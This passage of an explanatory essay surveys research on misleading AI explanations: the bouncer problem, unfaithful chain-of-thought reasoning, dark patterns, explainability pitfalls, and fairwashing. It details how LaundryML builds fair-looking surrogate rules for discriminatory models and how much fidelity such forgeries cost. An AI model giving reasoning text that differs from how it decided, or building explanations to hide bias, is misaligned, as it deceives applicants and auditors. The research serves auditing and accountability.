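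Zhou and Joachims then let auditors see all the decisions and justifications together, and many contradictions appeared. For the racist system, the average justification matched the decision in only 61% of the cases it could apply to. But the figure for the original COMPAS scores was also only 67%, because any short justification has exceptions. Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold for separating dishonest justifications from merely simple ones.

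### Why one explanation cannot expose a lie

A nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will give another reason, such as their shoes. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove that someone who receives one decision and one explanation from a remote service cannot detect this kind of lie.

They divide the features of a case into legitimate ones, such as time in the job, and forbidden ones, such as age. A model is legitimate if changing only the forbidden features never changes its decision. An honest explanation must also give a reason that leads to the same decision for everyone it applies to. The applicant can check that the reason is true of her and fits the decision she received, but she cannot check whether other people it applies to get the same decision.

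A dishonest service exploits this gap. It makes the decision with its real model, C, which uses the forbidden features. It then builds a second model, C′, which ignores those features but gives the same decision for this applicant. It sends her the decision from C with an explanation of C′.

A suitable C′ always exists. The crudest version refuses anyone whose legitimate features exactly match hers and accepts everyone else. There are many less suspicious versions, because exactly half of all possible legitimate models refuse her. Each model that refuses her can be paired with one that accepts her by reversing all its decisions. An honest service that really used C′ would have sent her the same letter, so she has identical evidence in both cases and cannot tell the honest service from the dishonest one, however carefully she reads it. This is a logical result that does not depend on how the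 real model works.

Suppose a bank refuses people over 60 who have been in their job for less than two years. It refuses a 62-year-old woman who has been in her job for 18 months. To explain the refusal, it takes the branch of its decision tree that applied to her and removes the age test, leaving the rule "refuse anyone with less than two years in their job". This rule applies to her and matches the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan give an algorithm that does this to any yes-or-no decision tree. Decision trees are already among the easiest models to read, so Rudin's remedy of using readable models would protect this applicant only if the bank also let her see the tree.

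The lie could be exposed if a man of 49 with an otherwise identical file got the loan. The two files would form an incoherent pair, with the same legitimate features but different decisions. Every model that uses forbidden features has at least one such pair, and no other model has any. Checking every possible file would therefore always reveal the use of forbidden features, but a model with dozens of features has far too many possible files to check.

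To test how hard the search is, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features, and swapped these between real profiles. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They estimate that to be 99% confident that no incoherent pair existed, a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. Calculating directly from the percentages gives lower figures, about 106 and 1,700, but these are still far more than someone applying for one loan could test. The service could also block anyone who sent too many queries.

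These numbers depend on the model, unlike the proof about single explanations. If swapping the forbidden features changed one decision in three, about a dozen pairs would probably be enough to reveal it. The proof assumes that the applicant sees only their own letter. An incoherent pair could appear in the list of other people's scores that the court's expert proposed in the Austrian credit case, or customers might find one by comparing their letters.

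### The argument applied to reasoning text

Rudin's argument does not transfer directly to language models, because reasoning text is not meant to copy the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue on other grounds that such text is not enough to explain an output. They require the steps to be sound, to affect the answer and to include all the relevant causes. If replacing a step with its opposite does not change the model's answer, that step was not a reason for the answer.

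Barez and colleagues collect experiments in which reasoning text fails these requirements, and suggest that the way transformers work is partly responsible. A transformer processes information along many paths at once, while text presents one step after another. A model asked for the square root of 144 might retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure and match the question to similar ones from its training, all simultaneously. Its text might mention only the multiplication, which would be correct mathematics but a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Deleting that line might leave the answer unchanged, because another path also leads to 12.

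This is a hypothesis about how models work, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is still emerging and comes mostly from smaller models. Korbak and colleagues' argument supports the opposite conclusion for hard tasks, where a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. Both can be right, since some tasks are easy enough for a model to do without writing anything down. Finding a square root is one, and refusing a loan may be another, in which case the reasons the model writes can differ from the ones it used to decide.

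Researchers often treat reasoning text as an explanation anyway. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The 244 include 16 of the 42 papers on medicine and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that critics confuse unfaithful reasoning text with incomplete text. One common test plants a hint in the question and counts the model's written reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the text doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any written account of a model's extensive parallel processing must leave things out. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed this test passed other tests of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues also accept that text can omit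 a good deal and still be informative, so the two sides differ mainly over which omissions matter. If an applicant was refused because of her district, an explanation that omits the district will mislead her, whether it is called unfaithful or incomplete.

Barez and colleagues also consider the reply that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Suppose a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook reasoning against the patient's symptoms, and if it holds, she has good grounds for accepting the diagnosis however the model reached it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats feature attributions as signals to use alongside other checks. But this works only when the reader wants to know whether the answer is right and can judge the reasons for herself. A loan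 applicant who wants to know whether her address counted against her needs to know how the model reached its decision, and she can't learn that from a sound argument for refusing the loan.

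## The view that the harm lies in how explanations are designed to persuade

A bank can mislead an applicant without stating anything false, even if it uses one of Rudin's readable models. It might cite her income in the refusal letter and leave out her district, the reason she would be most likely to contest. It might word the letter with such certainty that she never thinks of appealing. It might also show the reasons in its app only after she has accepted a smaller loan at a higher rate, or put them on the sixth page of a technical document.

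Some researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, therefore look for the harm in the design of explanations. They treat an explanation as communication, so in their view evaluating it requires both comparing it with the model and finding out what readers conclude from it.

### Rewarding the explanations people like

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its form allows, while a persuasive one matches it less closely to suit the reader. Simplifying counts as persuasion in this sense. A decision tree that imitates a complex model might need 40 levels, and cutting it to ten makes it readable but less accurate. Nobody can use a tree with 40 levels, so Herman does not treat persuasion as wrong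 in itself.

The harm begins when researchers choose between explanation methods by how much people approve of them. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches what they already expect. For example, if a loan officer believes that renters default and her model ignores housing, she may well prefer an explanation that mentions renting to one that correctly leaves it out. Herman argues that, past a certain point, explanations score better in user tests for resembling users' mistaken beliefs, even as they become less faithful to the model. Publication can make this worse, because journals favour methods that score well and other researchers copy them. Nobody may know whether those methods scored well because they were clear or because they matched people's expectations.

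One of Herman's remedies is to work in two steps. Developers would first build the most faithful explanation they can and measure its fidelity without asking anyone's opinion, and only then simplify or adapt it for the reader. The other remedy is to write the reader's expectations into the formula that the explanation has to minimise, by adding the term

C · Σ (y_user − y_expl)²

Here y_user is what the user expects the model to predict, y_expl is what the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts her own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the rest of the formula penalises the squared gap between the explanation's prediction and the model's. The model gives an applicant a 20% risk of default, and the officer expects it to give 60%. The best explanation implies a risk of 20% when C is 0 and 40% when C is 1, which is halfway between the model's prediction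 and the officer's prejudice.

The extra term turns the distortion into a number that a designer has to choose and an auditor could ask about. It doesn't remove the distortion, and a bank could set C high on purpose. Herman admits that finding out what each user believes takes a lot of resources and is never complete, and the paper reports no experiments of its own to support its argument.

### Designs that steer the user on purpose

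*Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) examines how a company could apply dark patterns from web design to explanations. It presents imagined screens for each of five established types. A company could apply a pattern through the wording of the explanation or through its place in the interface.

| Type | What the company does | Example on the screen |
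|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts the user's attempt to get an explanation or take control | Clicking "Why was this recommended to me?" on an advert opens the explanation and also the advertiser's page |
| Obstruction | Makes the explanation hard to find or understand | A recommendation comes with several pages of technical text about the classifier and an "OK" button |
| Sneaking | Uses the explanation for a hidden purpose | A map app justifies a route by listing shops on the way that the user has visited before |
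| Interface interference | Favours the settings that suit the company | An investment app preselects "hide explanations" when the user signs up |
| Forced action | Makes the user do something before explaining | A shop shows the reasons for a recommendation only after the user has placed the order |

Some of these designs only withhold an explanation, but that can mislead people too. Chromik and colleagues point out that people who know the law requires explanations of automated decisions may conclude from the lack of one that no algorithm was involved.

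The bank's letter most resembles a kind of obstruction they call nebulous prioritisation. A system that uses hundreds of factors shows only a few "important" ones, and the company defines importance in a way that leaves out a sensitive factor such as relationship status. If the text says the recommendation is based on "factors such as" those listed, it is true whatever the company omits. The person who passes on the explanation may not know about the omission either. In another of their examples, a system that assesses creditworthiness protects the bank's reputation by showing an employee only the reasons that nobody could contest. The employee would then mislead the applicant without meaning to.

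Even an honest designer can produce what Chromik and colleagues call a dark pattern. They apply the term both to listing hundreds of factors, which would overwhelm the reader, and to listing only a few, which can give a distorted picture. The form of an explanation is therefore not enough to show that its designer meant to mislead. Chromik and colleagues call for studies of which explanations help people understand. They suggest comparing each new design with a placebic explanation, because comparing it with no explanation at all sets too low a standard.

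Chromik and colleagues present all of these screens as possibilities and did not survey products to see whether any existed. Their closest real comparison is the cookie settings on websites that depend on advertising, where a legal duty to offer a choice led to screens that are tedious to use. They expect a similar result from a law that only requires explanations of decisions.

Obstruction has the clearest parallels in real products. Social Media Today, a trade publication, reports that TikTok put its "Why this video?" option in the Share menu, and that the panel gives a couple of reasons for the choice of video, qualified with the words "may include". It describes Meta's explanations of adverts as similarly generic. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well TikTok accounts could change what they were shown. The most effective explicit signal was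 marking a video "Not Interested", an option the paper describes as "unintuitively buried in the interface". That finding is about control rather than explanation, and neither source shows that TikTok meant to keep users uninformed.

Researchers have also reported dark patterns in how AI products present themselves. *SusBench* (2025) cites work on chatbots that make users feel guilty. It also cites work on "expertise fog" in OpenAI's GPT Store, a catalogue of customised chatbots, where the term refers to the alleged practice of obscuring what AI can't do. These practices could inflate trust in the answers, but they don't explain any particular answer.

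### Harm that nobody intended

Designers can also mislead people while trying to help them. Ehsan and Riedl (2021) introduced the term "explainability pitfalls" for such cases, with examples such as misplaced trust and overestimating what the AI can do. In the version published in *Patterns*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) add that without the term, researchers would have to speak of unintentional dark patterns, which is a contradiction.

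Intent separates pitfalls from dark patterns, so a designer who discovers a pitfall and then uses it to trick people has turned it into a dark pattern, even if nothing on the screen changes. Pitfalls are also harder to find in advance, because they may show up only when people use the explanation and react in ways the designer didn't expect. Ehsan and Riedl insist that this gives designers more responsibility and does not excuse them.

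Their case study is an experiment that Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, report in full. The participants were 96 students on an AI course at a US university and 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. They imagined that they were space explorers trapped in a dome, dependent on a robot to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing at this task. The robots ran on the same algorithm and made the same moves, and only their commentary differed:

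- One gave reasons for each move in ordinary English.
- One announced its moves without reasons, as in "I will move right".
- One displayed bare numbers, which were the algorithm's estimates of how good each available move was.

The researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers were or which move each one belonged to. Participants then ranked the robots, without ties, on five qualities, including how understandable and intelligent they seemed, and wrote down their reasons.

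The researchers included the numbers as a baseline and did not expect them to impress anyone. Yet the AI students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found it less understandable. Some wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Many expected to be able to act on the numbers later, but the numbers only rate the available moves and don't explain why one is better than another. Some people without an AI background took the numbers' "cryptic incomprehensibility" as a sign of intelligence.

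Ehsan and Riedl conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, but the rankings support a narrower claim. The participants without an AI background showed no detectable preference among the three robots on intelligence, so their written comments show only that some of them were impressed by the numbers. On the other four qualities, they ranked the robot with numbers below the one that announced its moves. Across both groups and all five qualities, the robot with numbers came last. The odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves, and 2.66 times as great for the robot that announced its moves as for the one with numbers. Participants also had no decision to make, so the experiment measured their impressions of the robots, not their reliance on them.

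The robot ranked first may be more worrying than the one ranked last. Its reasons were written by a text generator designed to produce plausible rationales, as if a person had made the move and thought aloud. The numbers were the values the algorithm used to choose its moves. Participants therefore preferred the commentary built to sound human to the one taken from the decision process, much as Herman predicted. The study did not test whether the reasons were false, and unlabelled numbers deserved a low ranking for understandability. But a company that chose its explanations by such rankings would not learn whether they were faithful.

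### Proposed remedies

Ehsan and Riedl propose changes in research, design and organisations. Researchers should study explanations with more varied groups, because the same explanation can mislead a student and a layperson for different reasons. Designers should encourage readers to reflect before accepting an explanation. They recommend "seamful" design, which deliberately shows where a system is limited or uncertain. In the robot experiment, for instance, the screen could have prompted the AI students to consider what would happen if the numbers were different. Organisations should train both designers and users to recognise pitfalls, involve users in the design, and resist incentives to put gaining users above everything else. In one exercise, managers imagine the worst headline that could appear about their product.

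Ehsan and Riedl did not test any of this. They accept that companies under market pressure have reasons to avoid slower, more demanding designs, and they leave open how to measure whether the training works.

In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, a paper for the Mirage workshop, Anik and Bunt (2026) reviewed the pitfalls that other researchers had described. They separated effects on users, such as over-reliance, misreading and frustration, from faults in the explanation itself, such as ambiguity, too much information, or no guidance on what to do next.

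They also reinterpreted a study in which 32 people assessed AI systems using explanations of the systems' training data. Some explanations were summaries and others were detailed, and some versions revealed the details only on demand. Participants preferred the detailed explanations, which increased trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding but took more mental effort. Revealing details on demand did not reliably reduce that effort. Chromik and colleagues had expected long explanations to put people off, which may still be true of technical text that users meet in the middle of another task. But length can apparently make an explanation more convincing when people have been asked to read it.

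Anik and Bunt did not observe a clear pitfall. Effort averaged a moderate 3.5 on a seven-point scale, even for detailed explanations. They were concerned that participants may have felt they understood the systems better than they did. They could not determine whether this happened, because they tested real understanding by asking participants to criticise the systems, and different people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. The detailed explanations may instead have taught participants more.

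Anik and Bunt's proposals are more concrete than Ehsan and Riedl's. An explanation of training data could carry a warning that it helps readers judge how well the data cover different cases but cannot show that an individual prediction is correct or fair. Teams could audit explanations under time pressure or in high-stakes settings, and keep a shared register of the pitfalls they find. Anik and Bunt also want designers to ask "what could go wrong if this explanation works too well?" Every explanation would include at least one appropriate next step, such as reporting a concern or passing the case to a person.

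### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues develop the last idea for language models. They argue that developers should judge a model's explanations partly by their actionability, meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and take suitable action. A high rating from readers would not be enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models tend to agree with and flatter their users, so people may accept an explanation because it repeats what they already believe. Technical vocabulary may also convince a layperson to accept an explanation when a doctor would notice its faulty reasoning.

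Proponents of this view suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for the reader to assess, rather than a report of how the model reached its answer. A medical system could be restricted to presenting the evidence for and against several diagnoses, leaving the choice to the doctor. Different models could argue for different positions before a group decides. A language model could put feature scores into plain words for people who can't interpret them, with a separate check for causes it left out or invented.

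Experiments could then compare people who see these explanations with people who see none, though Herrewijnen and colleagues have not run any. The experiments would measure accuracy, time, workload, how often people overrule good advice, and whether their confidence matches their performance. A persuasive explanation that led people to worse decisions would score badly, however much they liked it.

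They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is in tension with their advice to treat explanations as arguments. An argument can help a loan officer check a predicted default whether or not the model relied on it, but an applicant can't learn from it whether her district counted against her.

### Whether anyone can prove intent or test for pitfalls

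The line between dark patterns and pitfalls depends on the designer's intent, which outsiders rarely see. TikTok may have put its explanations in the Share menu to discourage people from reading them or because the screen had no room. In their investment app example, Chromik and colleagues themselves give an innocent reason for hiding explanations, which is to keep the screen uncluttered. Ehsan and Riedl make the line harder to draw in their 2024 version by saying that bad intent can also emerge from incentives, such as putting growth before responsibility. By that standard, a company could produce a dark pattern even if none of its employees set out to deceive anyone.

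A misleading explanation affects the user in the same way whether or not the designer meant it to mislead, but intent matters for blame. It is more practical to ask what the company did once it knew that users were drawing the wrong conclusion than to ask what the designer originally intended. If the company kept the design because the mistake was profitable, the pitfall had become a dark pattern. Finding out still requires the company's records or test results.

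A different weakness of the category of pitfalls is that almost anything can fit it. Anik and Bunt treat the higher trust that followed detailed explanations as a possible path to a pitfall, but they also treat the doubt that some summaries caused as a risk, because readers with too little detail may be unable to reason about the system. If both more trust and less trust can count as warning signs, no result would show that an explanation was free of pitfalls. Ehsan and Riedl concede that nobody yet knows enough to predict when an explanation will have harmful effects, and call for a taxonomy.

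Individual pitfalls are easier to test than the category as a whole. For example, the experiment supported the claim that unlabelled numbers make a robot seem more intelligent than announcing its moves does, but only for AI students and not for people without an AI background. Such a claim also requires a standard for how much trust the system deserves. The experiment had an unusually clear standard because the robots behaved identically, so their performance gave no reason to rate one as more intelligent than another. Few real products allow such a clear comparison.

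### When persuasion helps

Persuasion can also lead people to the right answer. Herman grants that explanations tailored to their readers are easier to understand. If a doctor dismisses a correct diagnosis because the explanation is unreadable, the explanation's fidelity does not help the patient.

How much persuasion helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications and the model's recommendation to approve or refuse is right for 80 of them. If she accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones, she decides 62 cases correctly. A more persuasive explanation that raises both rates to 90% increases this to 74. If the model is right in only 40 cases, the same explanation reduces her correct decisions from 46 to 42.

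Even with the better model, she accepts 18 errors, up from 14, and some of those errors may be loans wrongly refused. The average improves because she agrees with the model more often, though she is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model later deteriorates, perhaps because the applicants have changed, her habit of agreeing will make its mistakes more harmful.

An explanation improves a user's judgement only if it raises their acceptance of correct advice more than of incorrect advice. A confident tone can't do this if the system uses it for every recommendation. Fan and colleagues' attack relies on framing that makes wrong recommendations convincing. Wording that becomes more hesitant when the model is more likely to be wrong could help users, provided the model estimates its own reliability well.

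## Giving an unfair model a fair-looking explanation

A company can make an unfair model look fair by writing a set of fair rules, presenting them as the model's explanation, and truthfully reporting that the rules agree with the model in nearly every case. Developers commonly judge such surrogate models by their fidelity, meaning how closely they match the original model, so an auditor or a customer may take high fidelity as a sign of honesty. Researchers have tested that assumption by building fair-looking surrogates for unfair models and measuring how much fidelity they lose.

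### Perfect agreement with the wrong reason

An explanation can hide a model's use of a prohibited feature without losing any fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a model that has two input features, x₁ and x₂. Users would accept x₁ as a reason for a decision but would prohibit x₂. The model uses only x₂ and outputs 1 when it is zero or more. The explanation uses the same rule with x₁ in place of x₂. The two features are equal for every person in the population, so the explanation always matches the model and its fidelity is 100%.

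Testing the explanation on more people would not show that it misdescribes the model, because x₁ and x₂ would be equal for them too. The two rules differ only on cases that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the explanation outputs 1 and the model outputs 0.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof also assumes that users trust a model when its explanation includes the features they expect, leaves out those they would prohibit, and reaches some minimum fidelity. Under that assumption, this explanation would lead users to trust an untrustworthy model.

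Real features seldom match perfectly, so a second theorem covers the case where a company can only approximately reconstruct the prohibited feature from the others. It guarantees that a misleading explanation exists when

e + 2r + a ≤ t

Here e is how often the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model, and r is how often the best substitute model without prohibited features disagrees with it. The fidelity lost by keeping prohibited features out of the explanation of that substitute is a, and t is the most disagreement users will tolerate. If e is 2%, r is 3% and a is 1%, the disagreement is at most 9% and may be much smaller. Users who accept any explanation with at least 90% fidelity could then be misled.

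Using records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail, Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built a model that relied on race and gender to predict who would flee or commit another crime. They then searched for rules to explain the model, excluding any that mentioned race or gender and favoring those that mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. The resulting explanation agreed with the model in 98.2% of cases, and most of the law students who saw it trusted the model. An explanation that could also mention race and gender agreed in 98.9% of cases, a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

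An explanation with perfect fidelity hides the reason for the decisions but not their pattern. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a surrogate that agrees with it about everyone will show the same 20-point gap. To make the gap look smaller, the bank needs a surrogate that disagrees with the model about some people.

### How LaundryML builds the explanation

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They wrote an algorithm called LaundryML to show that a company could do this systematically. In their main scenario, a group of people, which they call the suing group, complains that a model's decisions were unfair and demands an explanation. The company needs one set of rules that accounts for the model's decisions about everyone in the group and looks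 fair.

LaundryML measures unfairness by demographic parity, which requires a model to give favourable decisions to the same share of each group:

unfairness = |P(approved, group A) − P(approved, group B)|

A 20-point gap in approval rates is therefore an unfairness of 0.20. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. The company runs its model on every member of the suing group and records the decisions. The method needs only these outputs, so it works for any type of model.
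2. A search algorithm looks for a short list of if-then rules that reproduces the decisions while keeping unfairness low. LaundryML adapts CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS.
3. The algorithm removes one of the conditions used in the best list and searches again without it. It repeats this with other conditions to collect many different lists, 50 in each experiment.
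4. The company chooses the list that suits it, either by a numerical test or by reading the candidates.

The search in the second step looks for the list with the lowest score:

score = (1 − β) × errors + β × unfairness + λ × K

Errors are the share of people for whom the rules and the model disagree, K is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule. The setting β, between 0 and 1, determines how much fairness counts relative to fidelity.

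Suppose two lists have three rules each and λ is 0.005. List A disagrees with the model in 3% of cases and has an unfairness of 0.20, while list B disagrees in 6% and has an unfairness of 0.05. With β at 0, list A has the better (lower) score, 0.045 against 0.075. With β at 0.5, list B has the better score, 0.07 against 0.13. Raising β alone can therefore make the method choose a list that hides the model's unfairness over one that describes the model more accurately.

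Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained on two public datasets. They picked the list with the highest fidelity among those that were at most half as unfair as the model.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Sensitive feature | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (1994 US census) | Earning more than $50,000 a year | Gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
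| ProPublica Recidivism (Florida) | Reoffending within two years | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The second fair-looking explanation is much weaker than the first. Its fidelity is 74.8%, so about a quarter of the suing group would find that its rules gave a different decision from the one they had received. Aïvodji and colleagues count a surrogate as fairwashing only if its fidelity is high, and 74.8% hardly qualifies.

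They also ran an auditing tool called FairML, which ranks features by their influence on a model's output. On the census data, gender ranked second for the original model and last for the surrogate. On the Florida data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth. An auditor who ran the tool on the surrogate, believing it accurately copied the model, would have found little to worry about.

A second version of LaundryML explains one decision at a time. It takes the person who complains and the tenth of the suing group most similar to her, then looks for rules that give her the same decision and treat those similar people fairly. Aïvodji and colleagues ran it for 2,634 women in the census data and 285 black defendants in the Florida data. All had received the unfavourable prediction, and the gap among people similar to them was more than five points.

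With β at 0.9, the algorithm found a suitable list for each of them. The remaining unfairness was zero for the women and at most half the original for the defendants. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a false explanation of a single decision always exists, and these results suggest that a company can also find one that looks fair for similar people.

The perfect success rate is less impressive than it sounds because each explanation has to match only one decision. A list of rules that gave everybody nearby the unfavourable decision would match it and score zero unfairness under the formula, but it might not satisfy the woman who complained. It is harder for LaundryML to produce rules for a whole group, because they have to fit many different decisions at once.

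### What it costs to hide a gap

Fidelity averages over everyone, so a company can hide unfairness to a small group with little loss of fidelity. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them belong to a minority. The bank's model approves 60% of the other 800 and 40% of the minority, a gap of 20 points. If the bank wants a surrogate that shows a gap of 5 points without changing the majority's outcomes, the surrogate must approve 55% of the minority, or 110 people instead of 80. It can do this by disagreeing with the model on 30 people, 3% of all applicants, so its fidelity can stay at 97%.

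The smallest possible loss of fidelity is the smaller group's share of applicants multiplied by the reduction in the gap, here 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3%. If the smaller group were half of all applicants, the same reduction would require a loss of at least 7.5%. If it were 2%, the loss could be as low as 0.3%, which few people checking a surrogate would notice.

The 30 disagreements in the example all concern minority applicants whom the model refused and the surrogate would approve. The surrogate agrees with the model about every majority applicant but only 85% of minority applicants. Of the 120 minority applicants whom the bank refused, a quarter could show that the published rules entitled them to a loan. The 97% figure is accurate, but it hides the fact that all the errors affect the people with the most reason to complain.

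A real surrogate may not get this close to the minimum, because a few readable rules cannot pick out exactly the right 30 people. On the census data, LaundryML reduced the gap by 7.2 points. This required disagreeing with the model in at most 3.6% of cases, because the smaller of two groups is at most half the total, but the rules disagreed in 9.2%. Much of the difference probably arose because short rules imitate a random forest poorly. A surrogate built honestly has the same problem, so a mismatch between the rules and an applicant's decision doesn't prove that anyone lied.

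### New people and new models

LaundryML fits its rules to a particular group. In preliminary experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues found slightly lower fidelity on people outside that group, so an auditor might be able to expose a forged explanation by trying it on others. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this on a larger scale in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. They trained four types of model on each of four datasets and explained them with three types of surrogate: rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

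They also used four definitions of fairness. In the case of a loan, these would compare:

- the share of each group that the model approves (statistical parity, another name for demographic parity);
- the share it approves among people who would default (predictive equality);
- the share it approves among people who would repay (equal opportunity);
- both of the last two shares at once (equalized odds).

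They set a limit on unfairness and looked for the surrogate with the highest fidelity within it, instead of choosing from a list of candidates. They repeated this for 300 limits to measure how much fidelity a company loses with each reduction in unfairness. The table gives the results for logistic regression surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the model. The fidelity figures hold for all four definitions of fairness.

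| Dataset | Groups compared | Model's gap under statistical parity | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (48,842 people in the US census) | Women and men | 0.16–0.17 | Above 92% |
| Marketing (41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank) | Ages 30–60 and all others | 0.09–0.10 | Above 96% |
| COMPAS (6,150 offenders in Florida) | African-American and Caucasian | 0.24–0.28 | Above 81% |
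| Default Credit (29,986 card users in Taiwan) | Women and men | 0.02–0.03 | Above 90% |

The credit card result is weak evidence about how well fairwashing works, because the gap to be hidden in those models was only two or three points. The gap was far larger in the COMPAS models, and their surrogates had the lowest fidelity. In general, though, the forged surrogates were only slightly less faithful to the models' outputs than surrogates built with no limit on unfairness. An auditor who set a minimum fidelity low enough to accept honest surrogates would therefore accept many forged ones too.

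Testing the explanations on new people would miss most of the forgeries. Aïvodji and colleagues set aside about a sixth of each dataset, which the forger never saw, and measured the surrogates again on that data. Fidelity and unfairness were close to their values for the suing group, and fidelity fell considerably in only a fraction of cases. The test would also miss later forgeries, because a company could reuse the same rules to justify decisions about future applicants.

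This result is less surprising if we view fairwashing as an ordinary machine-learning task. The forger trains a fair model on a set of examples, using the unfair model's decisions as the correct answers. Developers already have methods for training models that stay fair on new data, and Aïvodji and colleagues point out that a forger could use them to reduce the remaining differences further.

They then examined what happens when a company replaces its model but keeps the old explanation. On the census data, with unfairness under predictive equality limited to 0.05, a surrogate built to explain a neural network agreed with it in 95% of cases and with three other types of model in 94%, 95% and 93%. Some combinations worked less well, and some surrogates did not transfer at all within the limit. But a bank that updated its model could often keep showing customers the old explanation without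 an obvious drop in fidelity.

The three other models were trained for the same task on the same data, so they probably made many of the same decisions as the neural network. A surrogate that matches one model will then tend to match the others, even if they reach those decisions in different ways. The same applies to surrogates that are not designed to mislead, and it is another reason not to treat fidelity as evidence of how a model works.

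### Measuring the opportunity

Since fidelity cannot separate honest surrogates from forged ones, Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring how much freedom a forger has. They consider the set of all explanations that match a model about equally well, an example of what researchers call a Rashomon set, and calculate the range of unfairness within it. The lowest value comes from solving

minimise unfairness(E) subject to error(E) ≤ v

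where E is an explanation and v is the most disagreement with the model that the auditor will accept. If the model has a gap of 17 points and some explanation with 95% fidelity has a gap of 3, the risk is high. If every explanation with that fidelity has a gap close to 17, a company cannot hide the unfairness without lowering the fidelity.

The range was wider for a neural network trained on the census data than for one trained on COMPAS data. This fits the other experiments, in which the researchers could disguise the census models while losing less fidelity.

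The measure shows only what a company could do, not whether it has done it. It also has limited practical use, because calculating it requires the model's decisions for many people, and an auditor who has those decisions and knows each person's group can calculate the model's approval gap directly. Fairwashing therefore works best on people who see the explanation and perhaps a fidelity figure but not the decisions behind it, as is usually the case for applicants.

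*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) explains that when several models make almost the same predictions, a company may be able to choose one that still discriminates but produces a harmless-looking explanation. For example, a model might use race or gender to predict diabetes while its explanation lists only benign inputs.

### Evidence from real companies

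All of these results are demonstrations in which researchers trained the models on public datasets, chose the definition of fairness and built the explanations themselves. Public evidence that a company has trained a surrogate to hide discrimination is hard to find, if any exists.

The closest case concerns Earnest, a US student-loan company that agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the state Attorney General's Office, until September 2017 Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate of borrowers from their college. The office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

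The office also alleges that Earnest gave some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. Employees who declined an application manually had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors the models used, such as the college's default rate or rank. If the real reason was missing, employees chose another one. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its decision.

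Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission. The office does not allege that the company built a false surrogate or designed the menu to hide bias. But if the allegations are true, an applicant could have lost points because of her college and received a letter that gave a different reason. She would have had no cause to suspect that the factor existed, let alone that it affected some racial groups more than others.

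The remedies concern the model's decisions more than its explanations. Earnest must test its lending models for unfairness every year and keep records of each application's inputs, the model's prediction and the outcome. The office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), adds that the company will stop using the college default rate.

Other cases, such as the Austrian credit dispute, have less in common with LaundryML. The explanation in that dispute contradicted the decision, whereas a competently faked explanation would have agreed with it. Nothing in the case shows that the credit agency was hiding discrimination.

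Facebook has used selective explanations on a large scale. IEEE Spectrum's *It's Too Easy to Hide Bias in Deep-Learning Systems* reports that Facebook's explanations of adverts typically named only one of the user's interests, the most general one. A researcher cited in the article assumed that Facebook wanted to avoid seeming creepy, but the company declined to comment. A selective explanation doesn't show that the system behind it was unfair.

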